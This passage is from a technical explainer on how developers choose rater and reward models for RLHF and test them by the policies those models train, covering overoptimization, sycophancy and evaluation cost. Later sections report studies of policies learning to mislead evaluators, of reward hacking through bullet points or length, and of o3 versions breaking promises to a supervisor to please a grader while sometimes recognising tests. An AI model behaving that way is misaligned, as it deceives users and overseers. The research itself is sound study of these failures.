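| Llama | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

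The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 excluding the three reward models trained on reversed labels. The benchmark can therefore detect a very bad reward model, but it was misleading for choosing among decent ones in this experiment, because those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

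The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models that differed from the policy in lineage or training prompts. The Llama reward models were the best of the 17 at picking among answers from the same starting policy. They could evidently judge its early answers, so their judgments probably got worse as training changed those answers. Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they found that reward models tend to favor text from their own model family, which might pull a policy toward another model's style.

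The policies trained with the nine well-matched reward models were almost equally good. The experiment may understate the differences between the reward models, because the researchers tried several settings for each and reported the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from partway through training. A policy that later got worse would still have scored well. Developers who compare rater models should fit all the candidates on the same base model and prompts, since a mismatch in either could easily have a larger effect than the choice of rater model.

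### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the policy's current average and less likely if its score is below. The size of the change depends on how far the score is from the average and how often the policy writes the answer. If the answers a policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank those answers correctly.

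*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* turns this into a theorem about reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score. Raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the fitted one. Most of the proof rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration.

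Accuracy doesn't appear in this limit because it depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly because it gives a much higher score to one good answer. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every answer, which isn't true of a real language model.

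Multiplying every score by the same number can increase the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can give very different scores to answers that the policy never writes and almost equal scores to the ones it does write.

The researchers used several reward models to train a policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human judgments, they used the scores of a separate, stronger reward model as the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made another by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing how the answers ranked.

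| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version with the true order and smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the prompts, one of the fitted reward models outperformed the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them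 designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

Accuracy matters more when training runs longer. With the fitted reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner, and it can eventually fall. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found a closer link with best-of-N results than with PPO results.

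Variance also depends on the policy. In another experiment with public reward models, which one produced the best policy depended on the starting model. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy but was inaccurate. Training on it raised its scores the most, but raised the true reward less than training on some of the others.

### Errors that speed up training

Some errors in the reward can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy that often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one. Suppose it writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 in 20% of cases, the best answer, worth 1, in 1%, and bad answers worth −1 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of their model, the initial push toward each answer is its probability multiplied by its distance above the average:

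$$\text{mediocre: } 0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284, \qquad \text{best: } 0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016.$$

The push toward the mediocre answer is about 17 times as strong as the push toward the best one. As the policy starts giving the mediocre answer almost every time, its average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer is then very rare and only slightly better than average, so the policy is slow to learn it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer gets a positive push, so the policy reaches it sooner even though the reward is less accurate.

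A wrong score usually has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the answer is bad and its wrong score is still below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure for the second case, so that it ignores a wrong ranking if every answer that should have lost has a score below the policy's average.

To test the adjusted measure, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model in place of people. The adjusted measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations for all their measures stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The theory helps explain why accuracy fails but hasn't yet produced a measure developers can rely on instead.

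### When more optimization makes the policy worse

A reward model can predict nearly all labels correctly and still make the policy worse if training optimizes its reward strongly enough. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, constructs an example with three answers. The fitted reward puts 60% of its weight on the true chance that an answer is acceptable and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

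| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose raters compare pairs of different answers from the starting policy and always choose the more acceptable one. About 92% of the pairs are A against B, which the fitted reward orders correctly. It gets every pair that includes C wrong, so its accuracy is 92%. If training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy gives answer $z$ a probability of

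$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting policy's average acceptability is 0.74. Weakening the penalty first improves the policy and then ruins it.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 0.40 |

With a moderate penalty, the policy mostly shifts from B to A, which is an improvement. With a weak penalty, it shifts to C, the rare answer with the highest fitted reward and the lowest acceptability. More test labels from the starting policy would confirm the 92% figure but would not reveal the collapse.

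Four years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the same rise and fall in language models. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of people and label 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of the pairs, trained smaller reward models on the rest, and optimized policies against those. As optimization continued, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, the gain in true reward followed

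$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N sampling, the gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

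Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to the true reward can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though the true reward would rise by less than the score. The errors must have some other pattern, such as being especially large among the highest-scoring answers, as with answer C.

Gao and colleagues also provide some of the more direct evidence for log loss. They expected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would withstand optimization equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more data. Their results weakly supported this. But all their reward models assumed the logistic rule, so the finding may not extend to reward models fitted under different rater models.

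Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has labels on $M$ pairs. They prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

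$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels reveal nothing about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, a thousand labels limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million labels raise the limit only to 5.4.

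Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people in their experiments. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The practical advice is to increase $K$ only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels, because a policy that drifts further than the number of labels justifies may exploit errors.

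The formula fit both error-free and noisy labels. But the noisy labels followed the logistic rule, so the experiments don't show what happens when that rule is wrong. More labels also can't correct an error that raters share, such as mistaking length for quality.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a copy of the same policy. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

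The judges differed in how often they reached the right label for a bad reason. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct labels had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge can earn reward by adding bullet points instead of sympathy, just as policies can earn reward by adding length.

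Lai and colleagues count a label as correct only if the judge's reason matches a reference explanation. Across seven judges, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The researchers trained four of these six themselves. The stricter score still looks better, but accuracy was a reasonable guide apart from one very bad case. That case matters because people test reward models largely to avoid a collapse. The stricter score also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and decide whether the reasons match.

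Earlier studies had raised doubts about whether more accurate reward models train better language models. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Low reward variance could produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't test that explanation. It also evaluated the trained models with other reward models instead of people. In the same year, Wen and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and policy quality.

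In 2024, Frick and colleagues compared several measures of reward models with the performance of policies trained using those models. Lai and colleagues point out that the training used a fixed set of answers. It therefore couldn't show what happens when a policy keeps producing new answers and finds the ones that a reward model overrates.

Better test labels may strengthen the link between how well a reward model predicts labels and how well the resulting policy performs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. It is most relevant to developers who want a chatbot to adapt to each user.

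### Studies that change the rater model

Changing the rater model can change the policy even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose 94% of raters prefer a warm answer on a quarter of prompts, and 75% prefer a blunt answer on the rest. The plain logistic rule and the rule with a 10% lapse rate can both fit these shares exactly, but with different rewards.

| | Plain logistic rule | Rule with 10% lapses |
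|---|---|---|
| Advantage of warm answers on a quarter of prompts | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| Advantage of blunt answers on the other prompts | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Gain from always being warm, averaged over all prompts | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Gain from always being blunt, averaged over all prompts | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Better single style | Blunt | Warm |

The lapse rule counts most of the 6% who dissent about warm answers as inattentive, so it gives a much higher estimate of the preference for warmth. If the policy has to use one style everywhere, the two rules lead to opposite styles. A policy that adapts perfectly to each prompt would avoid this conflict, as does best-of-N sampling, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Real training falls between using a single style and adapting perfectly, since what a language model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

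Some differences in the size of the gaps don't have this effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the stand-in for people always preferred the answer with the higher true reward, so the logistic rule was wrong about how noisy the labels were. They corrected the scale of the fitted rewards after the experiments. Rescaling couldn't change which answer best-of-N sampling picks, and they expected it to have almost no effect on reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. With a penalty, doubling every reward is like halving $\lambda$, so the developer can undo it by doubling $\lambda$. Adjusting $\lambda$ can't undo the lapse rule's effect, because the rule widens large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

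The few studies that have tried other rules on language models give only partial answers. Sun and colleagues compared the logistic rule with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison from that answer alone. The classifier was competitive when they judged both by the quality of the answers picked in best-of-N sampling. This result supports the argument that ranking answers correctly is enough for best-of-N sampling, but it doesn't show whether the rule that predicts labels best also trains the best policy.

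KTO, the training method based on prospect theory, matched or outperformed comparison-based methods in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But KTO differs from those methods in more than its value function, and that function hasn't been tested on how well it predicts labels. So these results can't show whether better label prediction goes with a better policy, either.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the rule that gives each answer a vector predicted preferences more accurately than the logistic rule on a public benchmark, and policies trained with it won more comparisons than policies trained with the logistic rule. However, a language model judged those comparisons, so the policies may have improved more by that model's standards than by people's.

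## Testing the chosen model by the policies it trains

Published studies don't establish which rater model trains the best chatbot policy, so a developer who still has two or three candidates after the prediction test can compare the policies they produce. The developer first simulates how much worse the policy would be if the wrong candidate were chosen, then trains one real policy with each candidate. The developer evaluates the policies' outputs using new raters and independent checks, and uses labels on those outputs to test each candidate's predictions again.

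### Simulating a wrong choice

Model recovery estimates how often a developer would pick the wrong rater model, but not how much harm the mistake would do. To estimate that, the developer chooses a true reward and uses one candidate model to generate labels from it. The developer then learns a reward from those labels with each candidate, trains a policy on each learned reward, and measures the policy's return under the true reward. The developer repeats this with labels from each of the other candidates and records the returns in a square table, with a row for each candidate that generated labels and a column for each candidate used to learn from them. For chatbots, the developer can use a strong existing reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did.

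Suppose three candidates remain: the plain logistic rule, the rule with 10% lapses, and a rule in which raters are biased toward long answers. The developer has already used an experiment with padded wrong answers to set the strength of the length bias. In these invented results, the starting policy has a true return of 0 and the best policy has a true return of 1.

| Rule that generated the labels | Learned with plain rule | Learned with lapse rule | Learned with length-bias rule |
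|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Lapses | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Length bias | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Largest loss | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

A rule's loss is the difference between its result and the best result in the same row. If raters have a length bias, for example, the plain rule gets 0.40 and the best rule gets 0.93, so the plain rule's loss is 0.53. The length-bias rule has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.28, even though it does worst in two of the three rows. Comparing each result with the best in its row is fairer than comparing it with 1, because some raters' labels contain less information about the reward whichever rule the developer uses.

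Choosing the smallest worst case makes sense when the developer can't tell from labels which row is the real one, as with the plain and length-bias rules. If the developer has other evidence, weighting the rows by how likely they are is better. If the plain and lapse rows are equally likely, the lapse rule has the highest average return when the probability of a length bias is below about 34%, and the length-bias rule has the highest above that.

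Milli and Dragan filled in a two-by-two version of this table for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their results with real people differed from their simulated results, so the table should also have rows for raters who follow none of the candidate models exactly.

The simulation should also cover many tasks or groups of prompts, just as Knox and colleagues used 100 maps. Some of the tasks should differ from those the raters judged. Hong and colleagues point out that developers infer a reward, instead of copying people's behavior, so that they can use it in new situations.

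### Training comparable policies

The developer next trains real policies with each candidate model, using the same human labels, starting policy, prompts and amount of computing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise learned rewards from each set of labels with both the partial return and regret models. Training each policy more than once with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

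The policies should also end up equally far from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how strongly this distance can affect behavior. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In a simple case of their formula, a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, and every agreeing answer scores $d$ points higher than every correction. With a drift penalty of $\lambda$, the trained policy agrees with probability

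$$\frac{p\,e^{d/\lambda}}{p\,e^{d/\lambda}+1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 30% and $d$ is 1, the policy agrees 54% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1 and 76% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\lambda$, so if two candidates' rewards differed only in scale, using the same penalty for both could make one seem to train a much more sycophantic policy. The developer should instead adjust each penalty until the policies have the same KL divergence from the starting policy. In this example, the divergence is 0.12 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.45 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

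Comparing policies at one distance from the starting model isn't enough, because over-optimization can make a policy that leads early fall behind later. Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect of training on agreement can reverse direction. When the penalty is weak, training can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average, because a few of them score extremely high.

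A developer can check some of this before training a policy. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling then made a chatbot agree more often on those questions and less often on the others. A developer could run the same comparison on each candidate's learned reward to test for sycophancy, a preference for long answers or any other suspected bias.

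### Why approval is not enough

People who supplied none of the training labels should compare the policies' outputs without knowing which policy produced each one. The order of the outputs should be random, and no rater should see the same prompt twice. With 400 independent comparisons, a policy that wins 55% of them is two standard errors above an even split. The result is less certain if the same raters or prompts appear in more than one comparison.

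Even a careful blind comparison measures only approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants, one from judgments made right after a conversation and one from judgments made after a simulated outcome. A language model simulated people during training, but 200 people then tested the assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. After rating the assistant, participants who had bought something found out whether it met the requirement and could return it.

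| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have judged the assistants equally good.

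*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap between approval and correctness. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared these decisions with verified answers before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
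|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more likely to be correct after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on verified correctness instead, more outputs were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

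However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. The program had cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never received the texts. Neither the policy nor its reward could track which answers were correct, so persuasion was the main thing left to learn. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

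In the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full texts and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model with the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut off, but they didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic for human evaluation.

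The original human judgments are still good evidence that approval can rise without correctness, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the information they need. A developer comparing rater models should check that the reward model receives the relevant text, because leaving it out can ruin every candidate's policy.

Training can also make a policy favor whatever its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. When the grader rewards the right behavior, such a policy's outputs look the same as those of one that does what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of policy by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders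 valued honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
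| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The study concerns automated graders and doesn't show that learning from raters has the same effect. But a reward model is also an automated grader, so the risk applies to every candidate. A developer could repeat the test on each new policy. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is less reliable, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized this as a test and changed their answers.

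The blind comparison therefore needs checks that don't depend on raters' first impressions. Verified answers are the best check where they exist. Otherwise, researchers can give some raters much more time and access to outside sources, or ask them to judge again after learning what happened when someone followed the advice.

The policy's own explanations are a poor substitute for outside evidence. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of an AI system's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. They did so even though they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

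### Scoring the candidates again on new outputs

The new policies will produce answers that the original raters never saw, so the developer should collect labels on these answers and score every candidate again. The comparisons should include answers from all the new policies and from the starting policy. In the first scoring on the new labels, each candidate keeps the reward and other parameters it had before policy training.

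Suppose the plain rule predicts that 90% of raters will prefer answers from the policy trained with it to the starting policy's, but only 60% do. Its expected log loss is 0.98, worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. If the lapse rule predicts 70% for the same pairs, its loss is 0.70. But the lapse rule may do just as badly on answers from the policy trained with it, because training favors answers that the policy's own reward overrates. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the lapse rule is better. Each candidate should be judged on answers from every policy, with equal weight for each policy.

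A bad score can come from the reward model instead of the rater model. To find out which, the developer can refit each candidate's reward on half of the new prompts and score the candidate on the rest. If all the candidates now predict well, the data used to fit the earlier rewards probably lacked examples of such answers. If one still does worse than the others, its rule for turning rewards into labels is a more likely cause.

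The new labels still measure raters' approval. If a policy's wrong answers persuade raters, the candidate that gives those answers a high chance of winning will predict best. But it will train a better policy only if it treats persuasiveness as a bias and keeps it out of the reward. The developer can estimate that bias from pairs with verified answers, as in the experiment with padded wrong answers.

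### What counts as a rater's mistake

The developer has to decide what the labels stand for before removing a bias from the reward. The three roles Coyne distinguishes lead to different definitions of a mistake.

| What labels stand for | What a rater model should remove | How to check the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | Anything the designers would reject on reflection | Designers judge a sample blind |
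| Evidence about facts | Anything that leads raters away from the facts | Verified answers |
| Evidence about a community's standards | Careless answers and distortions from an unrepresentative sample | A new sample of the community |
| Raters' authority to decide | Only what raters themselves would withdraw | Representative raters with full information |

Subtracting raters' preference for length corrects a mistake if they are supposed to identify the more accurate answer, but it overrules them if they have authority over the chatbot's style. The lapse rule raises a similar problem because it treats most dissent from a very large majority as inattention. This may be reasonable for a question about drug doses, but on a political question it could discard a minority's votes.

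OpenAI's InstructGPT team said openly that it was training the system on its own preferences, and it used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff for hiring raters. Coyne considers this consistent with extending the designers' judgment. Selecting raters this way would defeat the purpose if they were meant to represent the public. Agreement between raters would also be a poor measure of quality, because a representative group should disagree when the public does.

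Even experts can disagree about what the labels should mean. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 between mental-health experts on how well chatbot replies respected boundaries. Roughly speaking, only 9% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes much of it to the experts' different frameworks and warns that an average score may not match any expert's judgment. If a rater model treats this disagreement as noise, the resulting reward will favor a compromise that perhaps nobody supports.

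Coyne recommends dividing the task so that each part can have suitable raters. Designers might judge the chatbot's tone, while people with relevant knowledge judge its factual accuracy and a representative group judges how it handles political controversies. A developer could then use a different rater model for each part. Someone would still have to decide how much each part counts when they conflict, and Coyne suggests also asking whose judgment should settle that.

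### When prediction and policy tests disagree

Suppose candidate A predicted the original labels at least as well as candidate B. Before comparing the policies trained with each candidate, the developer should write down how they will respond if that comparison conflicts with the label predictions in each possible way, and how large a difference has to be to count.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
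| A predicts better, but B's policy wins with raters and on the independent checks | Use B if the result holds in repeated runs and at several distances |
| A predicts better, but the policies do equally well | Use the candidate with the smaller worst-case loss in the simulation |
| A and B predict equally well, but B's policy does better on the checks | Use B |
| Raters prefer A's policy, but B's does better on the checks | Use B for facts; otherwise show the findings to whoever has the final say and ask again |
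| A predicts the original labels better, but B predicts labels on new outputs better | Refit both with the new labels and train again; use B if the policies then tie |
| Both policies do worse than the starting policy on the checks | Use neither; reduce the distance or revise the candidates |

The policy tests usually determine which model to choose, because the developer wants a good policy and predicts labels only to get one. But a policy test has fewer independent results than a label test. A thousand judgments of one policy give little evidence of how it would turn out if the developer trained it again. So B needs to win in repeated training runs before it replaces a model that clearly predicts labels better.

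Conflicts between raters and checks are harder to resolve for matters of taste. A wrong medical answer is still wrong if raters keep approving it. But if raters with authority over style still choose longer answers after learning that the extra paragraphs add nothing, the developer should accept their decision.

Revising the candidate models after each policy test would also overfit them to those tests, so the developer should set aside some prompts and raters for a final comparison.

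### The cost of each test

Simulation needs no new human labels, but three candidates require nine combinations. The full-text runs by Chandna and colleagues each took about three days on eight A100 processors. At that rate, nine consecutive runs would take 27 days, without repeats. Simulating with small models can take much less compute, but larger models may behave differently. At the same three days per run, training the three real policies would take nine days, or 27 with three runs per candidate.

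Human evaluation is expensive mainly because careful judgments take time. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation. At three minutes per answer, judging 250 answers from each of three new policies and the starting policy would take 50 hours and cost $1,500 to $3,000 at their rates for questions. Judging the same number of programs at ten minutes each would take 167 hours and cost up to $9,000. Verified answers cost little to reuse, but someone has to create them first.

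If the blind raters compare pairs of outputs, the same labels can be used for both tests, so scoring the candidates again can take little extra work. Refitting a reward needs more labels than scoring a frozen one, so the developer should refit only if the first scores are poor.

A developer who can't do several training runs can sample many answers to each prompt from the starting policy and select the one with the highest reward under each candidate. The developer can then evaluate the selected answers with raters and independent checks. This best-of-N sampling is a reasonable first test, but it uses only the order of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them, so choosing between the plain and lapse rules would probably still require training.
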